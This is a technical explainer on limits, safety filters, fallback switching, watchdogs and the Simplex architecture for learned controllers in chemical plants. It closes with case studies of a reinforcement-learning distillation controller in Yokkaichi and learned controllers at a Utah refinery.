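Checks for unfamiliar states predate most learned controllers. Qin and Badgwell's (2003) survey of commercial MPC products describes one that combined a linear model with a neural network. It calculated a confidence index and gradually turned off the network when the plant moved beyond the network's training data, leaving only the linear model. A policy that consists only of a neural network lacks this fallback.

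Some limits should depend on the state of the equipment. Qin and Badgwell report that when a lower loop has reached the end of its range, MPC may move that loop's setpoint in only one direction. In the reactor, when the cooling valve is fully open, the software should reject requests for a colder jacket but still accept requests for a warmer one.

### Safety filters

A safety filter predicts the result of a requested action and, if the result is unacceptable, replaces the action with the nearest acceptable one:

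$$u_t = \arg\min_{u}\,(u-a_t)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{x}_{t+1}(u) \in S$$

$\hat{x}_{t+1}(u)$ is the predicted next state and $S$ is the set of acceptable states.

Suppose the tank again has the faulty controller that repeats the last outflow. The inflow has risen from 1 to 1.5, the highest acceptable level is 8, and the outflow may change by only 0.1 a step. A filter that looks one step ahead does nothing until the level reaches 8. Holding the level there requires an outflow of 1.5, but the move limit allows only 1.1, so the level climbs to 9 before the outflow matches the inflow.

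A filter that looks further ahead would calculate that the outflow needs five steps to rise from 1 to 1.5, and would start raising it at a level of 7. Another solution, known as a control barrier function, restricts how much of the remaining margin each step may use:

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t$$

Here $h$ is the distance to the limit. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the filter first acts at a level of 6 and never changes the outflow by more than 0.1. The level approaches 8 without passing it.

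| Check | Model it needs |
|---|---|
| Clamp or move limit | None while running; an estimate of the process gain to choose the numbers |
| Joint limit on several inputs | The gain from each input to each output |
| One-step filter or barrier function | A prediction of the next state, including disturbances, with a margin for error |
| Multi-step filter | A prediction over many steps, and a backup action that keeps the plant safe afterwards |
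| Filter trained on data | A predictor of harm, reliable only in conditions like those in its data |

All these predictions can be wrong. For example, if the inflow meter reads 10% low, the barrier function lets the tank level settle at 8.75. The controller's training simulator is a poor choice of model for these predictions, as it is for the shadow-risk score.

A filter may also find no acceptable action, as the one-step filter did at a level of 8. MPC engineers usually treat input limits as hard but allow outputs to exceed their limits with a large penalty, because hard output limits can make the optimization infeasible after a large disturbance. A safety filter can likewise choose the action that causes the smallest violation.

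The barrier function prevents the tank from overflowing, but the controller is still useless. The log should therefore record how often the filter intervened and by how much, as in a shadow run.

### How limits fail

A slow drift can satisfy every move limit. At 0.01 degrees a minute, a twentieth of the permitted rate, the jacket setpoint would move 4.8 degrees in an eight-hour shift. The clamp stops it 2 degrees from the base value, but this limits the total drift only if the base stays fixed. If the software resets the base to the current setpoint at the start of each shift, the setpoint can be 6 degrees from its original value after three shifts. It is safer to let only an engineer change the base.

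Moves that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A jacket 2 degrees warmer raises the reactor by 3 degrees, and 3% less feed raises it by another 3, which takes it to 101 °C and past the alarm. A joint limit prevents this:

$$1.5\,\Delta u_{\text{jacket}} - \Delta u_{\text{feed}} \le 3.5$$

When the main inputs reach their limits, MPC may make excessive moves with inputs that have only weak effects, sometimes causing cycling or instability, according to Darby and colleagues. Gous adds that good models of these effects are often hard to obtain.

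Tight limits can prevent a controller from correcting a disturbance. Suppose a change in the feed would warm the reactor by 9 degrees. Cooling the jacket by the full 2 degrees allowed lowers the reactor temperature by only 3 degrees, so the reactor still passes its alarm temperature. Engineers can permit larger and faster moves in the safer direction, but they need to check which direction is safer. Cooling a reactor too far can let unreacted material build up, which then releases its heat all at once when the reaction restarts.

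Very small moves may have no effect if the valve sticks. Mark Darby says in Control Global's interview series *Model Predictive Control* that some MPC products therefore set a minimum move and add up smaller ones until the total reaches it. If that minimum exceeds the move limit, the valve never moves.

Windup occurs when a controller with memory keeps increasing a request that a limit is blocking. Suppose the jacket has been at its upper limit for an hour while the request has risen by 0.1 degrees a minute, from 2 to 8 degrees above the base. If the reactor then becomes too hot and the request falls at the same rate, the jacket doesn't start to cool for another hour. The usual cure feeds the difference between the applied and requested values back into the controller's integral memory $I$:

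$$I_{t+1} = I_t + k_i e_t + k_b(u_t - a_t)$$

A neural network that uses its own past actions as inputs should receive the values actually applied, as in shadow mode. The same problem can start in a lower loop that has run out of range. AspenTech documentation reproduced by Cuadrado Alvarado describes an MPC system that checks the lower loops for this on every cycle. If the information is unavailable, the documentation tells engineers to warn operations that there is no windup protection.

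A move limit also delays the controller's response, which can cause swings like those from late advice. The table shows how the tank responds when the inflow rises from 1 to 1.5 under the good controller, which sets the outflow to $L - 4$.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, no move limit | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
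| Level, outflow may change by 0.1 a step | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

The move limit turns an immediate correction into 25 steps of swings. By the time the outflow catches up with the inflow, too much liquid has collected, so the outflow keeps rising and then takes several steps to come back down. Doubling the rise in inflow from 0.5 to 1 increases the level's peak above its final value from 1.0 to 4.5, so a trial with small disturbances can miss the problem.

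### Why success under tight limits may not last

A tight clamp can hide an unstable controller, as half-followed advice can. Suppose the tank's incumbent keeps setting the outflow to 0.2 times the level, and a learned controller adds a correction of at most $m$. The correction is 2.3 times the level's deviation $x$ from its target, which is far too strong:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8x_t - \min(\max(2.3x_t, -m), m)$$

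The clamp stops the swings from growing at every step and limits them to $m/1.8$ either side of the target. If the clamp $m$ is 0.05, the level swings by 0.03, which is too small for a sensor that detects changes of 0.1. If the engineers widen the clamp to 0.5, the swing grows to 0.28. They might blame the wider clamp, even though the controller was unstable from the start.

Larger moves also take the plant into states where it responds differently. Siemens found that its linear model predicted two of the five controlled variables less accurately on data with much larger moves, probably because the process is strongly nonlinear. If the reactor's gain rises from 1.5 to 2.5 at higher temperatures, a controller that worked well within 2 degrees may overreact at 5 degrees. In another part of *Model Predictive Control*, Darby recommends testing near the expected limits as well as at the normal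 operating point.

Operators can also tighten the limits. Darby and colleagues report that operators who don't understand or trust an MPC system often "pinch" its inputs by setting the upper and lower limits close together. In the interview, Darby says that this reduces the benefits or hides problems, so some companies have reduced the number of limits that operators can change. Operators then switch off a controller that performs poorly, which forces someone to fix it. This makes sense for a mature MPC system, but during the first weeks of a learned controller, operators need a quick way to restrict it. Engineers can still learn about the problem if the system records every limit change and the reason for it.

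### Widening one limit at a time

Once the evidence justifies giving the controller more authority, engineers can widen one limit on one variable at a time. If they doubled both the clamp and the move limit and the reactor began to oscillate, they wouldn't know which change was responsible.

Engineers should repeat the worst-case calculation before each change. Widening the jacket's clamp from 2 to 3 degrees could allow the reactor to warm by $3 \times 1.75 = 5.25$ degrees, enough to reach the alarm without any disturbance. The plant would then depend on the operators' 10 minutes of warning, or on a check that stops further warming when the reactor reaches 96.5 °C. Engineers need to test whichever protection they rely on before widening the clamp.

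They can then widen the range slightly, perhaps from 2 to 2.5 degrees, and wait several times the reactor's settling time. If the controller never uses the added range, the trial provides no evidence about it. A small, deliberate setpoint change near the new limit can provide that evidence.

Engineers can also compare the swings before and after they widen the clamp. In the tank, the swings grew in exact proportion to the clamp. If engineers widen a plant's clamp by a quarter and the swings also grow by a quarter under similar disturbances, they should suspect that the limit is containing an unstable controller, and restore the old limit while they investigate.

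Letting a controller move another variable is a bigger change than widening the range of one it already moves. A policy trained to move both the jacket and the feed may behave strangely if the engineers lock the feed, because its training never included a feed that didn't respond. Training a separate policy for the jacket avoids this problem. But the policy that later controls both is a new controller, so its jacket limits should start narrow again.

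## Switching control and falling back

Limits keep a learned controller's mistakes small, but sometimes the plant has to take control away from it. The handover itself can upset the process, because two controllers rarely calculate the same setting at the same moment. A bumpless transfer is a switch that causes no jump in the control signal.

### A handover in both directions

Suppose a learned controller is about to take over the reactor's jacket temperature from a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative part). The PI controller adjusts the jacket temperature to hold the reactor at 95 °C.

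Before switching, the control system checks that the measurements are fresh, the plant is inside the operating envelope, and the learned controller has finished its last few calculations on time. It then aligns the learned controller's output with the current jacket setpoint. The system removes the PI controller's write permission at the moment it gives permission to the learned controller, so that the two never write to the setpoint at the same time. Finally, it reads the setpoint back and confirms that the jacket follows it. If anything fails, the PI controller resumes control.

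*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a similar sequence for replacing control software in a running plant. The new program first receives live data while its output goes unused, and the system switches to it once the output settles. Engineers can then delete the old program, but they have to keep it running if they want a fallback.

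Returning to the incumbent follows the same steps, except that there may be no time to wait. If the learned controller's computer has crashed, it can't help with the handover, so the incumbent has to be kept aligned all the time. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes this approach, using a PID controller that runs continuously in parallel. The PID controller takes over if the learned controller is unavailable or produces an out-of-range setpoint, or if an operator overrides it.

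### Why an idle controller causes a jump

As in shadow mode, a PI controller running in the background keeps adding up an error it cannot correct. To fix this, engineers use a method called tracking, which applies the same correction that prevents windup at a limit, $k_b(u_t - a_t)$. Here it pulls the PI controller's request $a_t$ towards the jacket setpoint in force, $u_t$.

Suppose the learned controller holds the jacket at 79 °C, which keeps the reactor at 93.5 °C. The PI controller's error $e$ is then 1.5 degrees. Suppose the PI controller also starts by requesting a jacket setpoint of 79 °C, and adds a fraction $k_i = 0.02$ of the error to its integral term each minute. Without tracking, the requested setpoint rises by 0.03 degrees a minute and is 7.2 degrees too high after four hours. If the PI controller takes over at that point, the jacket setpoint jumps from 79 to 86.2 °C. With a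 proportional gain of 0.5, the reactor peaks at about 98.6 °C half an hour later, above the 96.5 °C at which the system warns the operators.

With tracking on and $k_b = 0.5$, the request is 0.03 degrees too high after one minute. In the next minute, tracking removes half of this gap while the error adds another 0.03, so the gap becomes 0.045. The gap levels off at $k_i e/k_b = 0.06$ degrees. The jacket setpoint hardly moves at the switch, and the reactor warms to 95 °C without overshooting.

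MPC has a similar problem with its state estimate, a running calculation of plant conditions that no sensor measures directly. The controller calculates this estimate from past measurements and inputs, so it must be given the inputs the plant actually received. MathWorks' *Switch Controller Online and Offline with Bumpless Transfer* simulates an operator taking over from an MPC controller for 90 time units and then handing control back. When the controller receives the operator's inputs, the return is smooth. Without them, it updates the estimate as if its own output were reaching the plant. That output climbs to its limit, the estimate becomes inaccurate, and the return causes a large bump.

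### Learned controllers with a stale memory

When a learned controller that uses its own last action as an input returns to control, that input must be the value then in force, as in shadow mode. A recurrent neural network is harder to align because it carries a hidden state from one step to the next, a set of numbers that summarises recent measurements and actions. If the network went offline at 06:00 and returns at 10:00, its hidden state still describes the plant at 06:00. Engineers usually can't correct the numbers by hand, because no single number represents the jacket temperature or the feed rate. Resetting them all to zero puts the network back at the start of a training run, where conditions may be nothing like those in a reactor in the middle of production.

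One solution is to keep the network running in the background on live data, feeding it the jacket setpoints actually applied instead of its own. Another is to replay recent records through it before the switch. *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric* (Gu, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that fills a service's working buffers from past data before the service goes live. To find out how much history a recurrent network needs, engineers can replay the same records from two different starting memories and measure how long the outputs take to agree.

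Even if the network's memory is up to date, it may differ from any that arose in training. If the network's own actions produced every training history, none of those histories included a morning of manual operation. Training the network on cases where it takes over from an operator would help.

A neural network also has no integral that the software can adjust to match the setpoint in force. The software can instead add an offset at the switch and let it fade:

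$$u_t = a_t + (u_0 - a_0)\lambda^t$$

If the jacket is at 79 °C and the network requests 80.6 °C, the offset starts at −1.6 degrees. With $\lambda = 0.9$ a minute, the first move is 0.16 degrees, and after 20 minutes only 0.2 degrees of the offset remain. The decaying offset removes the jump but does not correct a bad request. If the network computed 80.6 °C from a stale memory, the jacket still ends up close to that temperature, so engineers need to check the request before the switch.

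### Watchdogs

A watchdog is a separate check that the learned controller is running and that its data are up to date and plausible. It should run in the plant's control system, not on the learned controller's computer, because a crash of that computer would otherwise stop both the controller and the watchdog.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The learned controller raises a counter after each completed calculation, and the control system checks that the counter moves | A program that runs normally on bad data |
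| Deadline | Each new setpoint must arrive within a fixed time | A wrong setpoint that arrives on time |
| Data quality | The watchdog checks the age of each reading, its quality flag, long runs of identical values and disagreement between sensors | Slow drift in a sensor that has no second sensor to compare with |
| Output plausibility | The watchdog checks the range and step size of each setpoint, and looks for outputs that freeze or swing | A wrong setpoint in the normal range |

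A counter is better than a signal that reads "OK", because a frozen program can leave "OK" on the screen for hours. The program should increment the counter only after it finishes a calculation. Otherwise, one part may keep counting after the part that calculates setpoints has stopped.

The right age limit for data depends on the process. Gu and colleagues' system, which adjusts machine settings on factory lines, must not act on data more than about two seconds old. A controller for a reactor with a time constant of 20 minutes can use older readings.

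Heartbeats are useful in the other direction too. *Design and Verification of the JUNO Liquid Filling Control System* (2025) describes a supervisory computer that monitors the heartbeat of the industrial controller that fills the JUNO neutrino detector in China with liquid. A lost heartbeat raises an alarm across the whole control system. A learned controller similarly needs to detect when the plant has stopped applying the setpoints it sends, or its memory goes stale.

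### Time-outs and shedding

When a setpoint fails to arrive, the control system usually holds the last one. If no new setpoint arrives before a time-out expires, the system switches the loop to a simpler mode, which engineers call shedding. For a controller that acts every three minutes, a seven-minute time-out would allow one missed setpoint but not two.

Many industrial loops already have a fallback function. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)* lists the options for a loop that takes its setpoint from an outside computer. If that computer's signal fails, the loop can shed to automatic mode, in which it controls to a local setpoint, or to manual mode, in which the operator sets the output. Each option has a "no return" version, which stops the loop from going back to the outside computer when the signal recovers.

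Engineers need to test what restarts the timer. NI describes a setpoint that the computer has not updated in time, while a post in *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a thread on a forum for users of Emerson's control systems, describes a value that has not changed. If the timer requires a change, a learned controller that correctly repeats 80 °C for an hour would needlessly lose control.

Holding the last value is fairly safe when it is a setpoint for a working PID loop and the plant is steady, but can be dangerous when it is a valve position. In the tank, if the learned controller fails with the outflow at 1 just as the inflow rises to 1.5, holding the outflow raises the level from 5 to 8 in six steps.

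The held setpoint may also have been needed only briefly. Suppose a learned controller raises the jacket setpoint to 82 °C to counter ten minutes of cold feed, then fails before lowering it again. If the system holds 82 °C after the cold feed has passed, the reactor eventually settles 3 degrees too warm.

The alternative is a preset value, such as the jacket's base temperature of 80 °C. With Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings*, engineers can choose between holding and a preset separately for different faults, including a failed measurement and a failed setpoint. Separate settings matter because the fallback may need the part that failed. If the reactor's only temperature sensor breaks, shedding to a PI controller that uses the same sensor will not help, so the system has to set the jacket to a preset temperature and call an operator. A preset can also become wrong, for instance after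 a change of product grade, so engineers have to review it whenever normal operation changes.

### The Simplex architecture

Watchdogs catch a controller that has stopped or produces implausible values, but they miss one whose plausible outputs are driving the plant towards an unsafe state. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, covers this case by monitoring the plant's state. It combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the plant leaves the region from which that controller can recover.

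Sha and colleagues wanted to make it easier to introduce new technology into running factories. They describe a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. They demonstrated their approach on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. They invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software, and the trusted controller kept the pole up.

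Under the rule in Sha (2008), *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the monitor accepts a command if it predicts that the plant would still be within the trusted controller's stability region afterwards. It doesn't have to check whether the command is the best one, or even a correct one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler backup can handle. The backup is based on control laws that the Boeing 747 had used for over 25 years.

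The trusted controller can be much less capable than the learned one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this difference as fundamental to Simplex. A backup for the reactor could ignore energy use and only keep the temperature safe. A robot's backup may just stop the robot, but stopping isn't always safe in a chemical plant, since a reactor may keep producing heat after its feed stops.

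Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied this architecture to neural networks that controlled a pendulum and a small rover. They ran the trusted controller and the monitor in a protected part of the computer, separate from the network, so that the system could also switch to the trusted controller when the network missed a deadline. In their experiments, switching prevented faults caused by the network. Both machines are much simpler than a process plant, where it is harder to work out the states from which the trusted controller can recover.

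### Why the switch must come early

A plant can be within all its limits even when no control action can keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet crashed but cannot stop in time.

The tank works the same way. The look-ahead filter had to act at a level of 7 to keep the level from passing 8, and a trusted controller needs the same margin. If the inflow exceeds the outflow by $d = 0.5$ and the controller can raise the outflow by $r = 0.1$ a step, the further rise after it takes over is

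$$\frac{d(d-r)}{2r}$$

which is 1.0 here. The table adds some imperfections one at a time.

| Situation | Rise before takeover | Rise after takeover | Allowance for level sensor | Latest safe level for the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, perfect measurements | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Switch takes two steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Level sensor may also read 0.2 too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
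| Inflow may also be 0.1 higher than measured | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 5.1 |

In the last case, the monitor has to switch away from the learned controller when the level is barely above its normal value of 5. Engineers can widen the learned controller's operating range by improving the equipment around it. For example, an outlet valve that moves twice as fast would raise the switching level from 5.1 to 6.0.

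A delay of two steps is realistic. Sha and colleagues prove that, in one version of their design where three computers monitor each other, the group replaces a faulty leader within two of the longest sampling periods after the fault becomes detectable. That limit is a fraction of a second for a pendulum, but six minutes if the longest period is three minutes.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable region in advance or simulate the trusted controller's response from the current state at every step. Hobbs and colleagues explain that advance calculations tend to underestimate the region and become intractable for complex systems. Simulation at every step is usually easier, but its forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go. Engineers may be unable to prove a region for a large distillation column, and may have to rely on a range of conditions from which the incumbent controller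 has recovered many times. Even a proven region applies only while the plant's equipment is working, because the trusted controller can't use a stuck cooling valve either.

A small safe region limits how useful the learned controller can be. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several backup controllers and switch between them to suit the conditions, which enlarges the range in which the learned controller may act.

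Switching too early is also a problem. Hobbs and colleagues describe an automatic system on F-16 fighters that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out and was diving. During its development, one pilot said that pilots would probably turn it off after a single false activation. The developers therefore asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to make the system wait until an alert pilot would already have acted. Plant operators can likewise turn off a monitor that keeps interrupting a controller that is working well.

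### Repeated switching

If the monitor takes control from the learned controller when the level reaches 5.8 and returns it as soon as the level falls below 5.8, the two controllers may alternate every few steps. This wears out valves and can make the plant unstable even if each controller is stable alone.

Suppose controller A removes any level error in one step but causes a temperature error twice as large, which it removes in the next step. Controller B does the same with level and temperature swapped. On its own, either controller clears a 1% error within two steps. But if they alternate, A turns a 1% level error into a 2% temperature error, B turns that into a 4% level error, and the error keeps doubling.

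A dead band prevents rapid alternation by using different thresholds for taking control from the learned controller and returning it. The monitor might take control away at 5.8 and return it only below 5.2. A minimum delay, such as 20 steps under the incumbent controller, has a similar effect. Neither measure fixes a bad controller, which will still cause repeated switching, only more slowly. The system should therefore count the switches and lock out the learned controller after, say, the third one in a shift.

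The "no return" options for shedding are a stricter solution because someone has to restore control by hand, but a ten-second network fault at night can then keep the learned controller off until morning. A plant could allow automatic return after a brief loss of communication but require a person's approval after the controller has pushed the process towards a limit.

### The operator's off switch

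At the two cooling plants where Luo and colleagues tested a learned controller, rule-based control ran the equipment by default. The plant accepted the learned controller's recommendations only after an operator flipped a switch on the plant's side. Rule-based control resumed automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. The researchers and Trane could also each turn off the learned controller by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could return.

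A switch on the plant's side still works if the learned controller's computer has frozen. It should be on the operators' normal screen, which should clearly show which controller controls each setpoint. Operators also need to know what the plant will do after they press the switch. "Off" might mean that the PID loops hold their last setpoints, that the jacket returns to 80 °C or that the PI controller resumes. An operator who expects one of these and gets another may make the upset worse.

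Drills show whether the switch works and how long operators take to respond. The reactor's move limit was based on a response time of 10 minutes. If operators take 15 minutes in a drill, the safe rate falls from 0.2 to about 0.13 degrees a minute. Drills should include night shifts and cases in which the learned controller fails halfway through a move. They also give an early sign of whether operators can still run the plant by hand.

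The incumbent needs maintenance too, whether it is a PI controller or rule-based control like the fallback at one heating network. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes the usual practice in buildings, where engineers tune the valve loops once, at commissioning. A fallback last tuned three years ago may be tuned for a clean heat exchanger that has since fouled. Running the incumbent for one shift a month would reveal this and provide fresh data for comparing it with the learned controller.

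### How often operators switch controllers off

The history of advanced process control suggests that operators will use the switch. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, from the early 2000s, cites a Shell survey in which advanced controllers were on 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants in which the average was 77%. At those rates, the controllers would be off for 51 and 84 days in a year of continuous operation.

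These averages include time when a controller was off for reasons other than an operator's distrust, such as a broken analyser. But the article reports that operators quickly adjust or shut off a controller that pushes towards limits they don't understand. Forbes and colleagues add that an operator who does not understand a controller's moves may leave it off for the rest of the shift.

Oil & Gas Journal also gives much bleaker figures, with 25% of MPC applications failing within months and another 40% within about three years when they get too little support. The article cites no source, and its author worked for a company that sold software for monitoring controllers. Control Global reports that companies turn off about 65% of projects without regular maintenance in the second and third years. The Oil & Gas Journal figures also add up to 65%, so both may well come from the same source.

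Newer public uptime figures are scarce for both learned controllers and MPC. Mipac's *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing* describes the same pattern at mineral-processing sites but gives no percentage. According to Mipac, which sells services to such plants, the model has almost always drifted from current conditions and nobody on site can retune it. A learned controller could fail the same way, and retraining a neural network may take skills that are even rarer on site.

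Uptime can overstate a controller's usefulness, because a controller still counts as on when operators have set narrow limits that leave it little room to act. If operators mostly switch a controller off during upsets, its record will also contain mostly calm hours, as the record of an advisory stage can. If operators record the time, plant conditions and reason for every switch-off, engineers can count the upsets that the controller never had to handle.

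## What happened in plants that closed the loop

A learned controller has run two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since early 2022. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, and the automation company Yokogawa report that the controller uses 40% less steam than manual control. Few other companies have published as much about a learned controller in closed loop. An American refinery reports smaller gains. In simulation, a learned controller at a research factory in Germany outperformed the rules it replaced, but it had no advantage on the real equipment.

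### The butadiene column in Yokkaichi

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. It is heated by steam and by waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, which is cheaper but varies. Rain or a sudden drop in temperature can also upset the column. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that they had tried and failed to automate the job with the DCS and with advanced process control.

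That history made the column a good candidate. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, says in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) that the company did not want to replace PID loops or advanced control that already worked well.

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It is called "factorial" because it splits up the choice of action. If two valves each have ten possible moves, learning a separate rule for each valve means rating 20 moves instead of 100 combinations. FKDPP also keeps each new version of the policy close to the last, so one misleading trial cannot change it much. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, says in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy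 Using Artificial Intelligence* that training took about 30 trials in a simulator. Before this project, Yokogawa had tried the algorithm on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulation of an entire chemical plant.

The project ran from August 2020 to February 2022 with a Japanese government subsidy, according to Yokogawa (2022). The team trained the controller in a plant simulator, then checked it against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. If engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they sent it back for more training. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing the ones they accepted into the DCS. The team wanted to know whether the product stayed within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the advice.

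On 17 January 2022, the plant closed the loop, and the controller began moving the valves itself within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. The companies' accounts do not give the values of those limits, so outsiders cannot tell how far or how fast the controller may move a valve. The only published figure is for performance. Staff say the controller works within 5% either side of the target level, and they would like to reach 2%.

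Operators can switch the controller off and return to normal DCS operation. On this column, that presumably means adjusting the valves by hand, because no automatic controller did so before. The fallback therefore depends on an operator being free to take over, whereas a PID loop would hold its last setpoint.

The first run lasted 35 days (840 hours), with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. Hasegawa writes that the companies had required at least 30 days under the controller before a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and that shutdown ended the run. Hasegawa also says the column had already met its specification most of the time under manual control, with only occasional brief upsets. The result is therefore good but not a dramatic change, and 35 days is weak evidence about faults that occur once a year.

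Some operators also had doubts that did not lead to takeovers. One plant employee recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators who asked whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They left it on, so the calls would not appear in any record of uptime or takeovers. Staff say that operators are now comfortable with the AI and have learned from some of its moves.

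After the shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, without problems related to the model, according to Sakura.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the controller stayed the same. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. The later account from the plant describes a new, more stable version that started up in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both could be true if the old model would also have worked, or if the accounts refer to different shutdowns. But the year-long trial probably did not test exactly the controller that ran for the first 35 days, and the four years may cover several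 versions.

### The 40% steam saving

The companies compare steam use under the controller with steam use under manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement defines the baseline more narrowly, as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If the column also used steam for other purposes, its total steam use fell by less than 40%. The accounts do not give the saving in tonnes or explain how the companies allowed for changes in feed, weather and production rate.

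A saving of this size is plausible because steam only has to supply the heat that waste heat does not. Suppose the column needs 10 units of heat and the operators took 5 from each source. A controller that takes 7 from waste heat and 3 from steam cuts steam use by 40% with the same total heat. A column without unused waste heat cannot save steam this way, so the figure should not be generalized to other plants.

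An operator would plausibly also leave some waste heat unused. If the waste heat supply drops suddenly, the column cools, so an operator who checks the valves every 15 minutes needs a safety margin. A controller that acts sooner, or moves both valves together, can work with a smaller margin. Plant staff say an operator cannot adjust the two valves at the same time.

### Neural networks in older controllers

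Yokogawa calls the 35-day run a world first, based on its own survey of AI that directly changes the manipulated variables in a chemical plant. The claim depends on that definition, because neural networks have been part of closed-loop control since the 1990s, when vendors began to use them inside MPC as models of the process.

Polymer plants were among the early users. One polyethylene reactor may make many grades of plastic, and the same change in hydrogen feed can affect the product very differently from grade to grade, so a linear model that works for one grade can be wrong for another. Qin and Badgwell's 2003 survey of commercial MPC includes a product for such processes, Pavilion Technologies' Process Perfecter. Its neural network learned how strongly the inputs affected the outputs at different operating points, and a simpler model described how quickly those effects appeared. An optimiser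 then calculated the control moves within explicit limits.

In these systems, the network supplied the predictions and the optimiser chose the actions, so engineers could check the predictions before they closed the loop, as with any MPC system. A policy like the one in Yokkaichi gives them no predictions to check, though the long advisory stage there partly made up for this.

### The Big West refinery

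Big West Oil operates a 36,000-barrel-a-day refinery in North Salt Lake, Utah. Travis Legrande of Big West and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit, which supplied the learned controllers, described the project in a trade magazine in 2025. Both companies benefit if readers think the project succeeded.

Imubit first fits a neural network to years of plant records for use as a simulator. It then trains a controller by reinforcement learning over hundreds of thousands of runs in this simulator. The finished controller runs on a computer at the refinery, isolated from the cloud system used for training. It connects to the site's existing advanced process control or DCS and adjusts temperatures and heat inputs. This suggests that it sets targets for existing loops, whereas the controller in Yokkaichi moves the valves itself.

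The first application was a debutaniser, a tower that separates lighter hydrocarbons from gasoline. It was too small for the refinery's needs and often ran close to flooding, when liquid backs up in the tower and the separation deteriorates. Operators handled this differently from shift to shift and generally ran the tower cautiously. The learned controller adjusts the heat at the bottom and the temperature of the liquid returned at the top. Big West reports that the tower's operation improved within a day or two and that throughput rose by 2%.

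The second application was a tower that strips light material out of diesel. Diesel has to meet a minimum flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite, and the refinery had kept 5–10 °F above the minimum. With the controller adjusting two of the tower's temperatures, the flash point varied less, and the operations team gradually lowered the target, cutting the excess by about 4–5 °F.

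The diesel result may not be due entirely to the controller. The project also gave operators a continuous estimate of the flash point, and Legrande and McCloud say that consistent, accurate predictions gave the team the confidence to lower the target. With better estimates, the team might have lowered it somewhat even if they had kept adjusting the tower by hand.

The 2% gain at the debutaniser is hard to judge for a different reason. Suppose engineers compare weeks with the controller on and weeks with it off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly

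$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

weeks of each, where $\sigma$ is the ordinary variation from week to week. If throughput varies by 4%, detecting a 2% gain takes 64 weeks with the controller on and 64 with it off. If the engineers can explain most of the variation by differences in feed and weather, and reduce $\sigma$ to 1%, four weeks of each are enough. By the same formula, a 40% steam saving would stand out within a week or two even if weekly steam use varied by 10%. The Big West account does not describe the comparison behind the 2%, so readers cannot tell whether it was long or careful enough.

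The account gives more detail about the preparation. Big West's data storage had compressed the records so heavily that a model could not learn the relationships between signals, and Big West had to change this before the project could continue. Legrande and McCloud also warn that a model cannot learn the effect of a setpoint that never moved, which is close to Skogestad's objection to learning from plant records. They chose the debutaniser partly because its controller was simple enough for operators to follow. Senior operators checked the model's predictions, but the account does not specify how long the controller spent in shadow or advisory mode, if it went through either.

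Operators also learned from the controller. They used to make one change, then wait for a new sample. After seeing the controller make several small adjustments at once, they began to run distillation the same way at consoles that had no learned controller. This is good for the refinery, but the units without a controller no longer show how operators ran them before.

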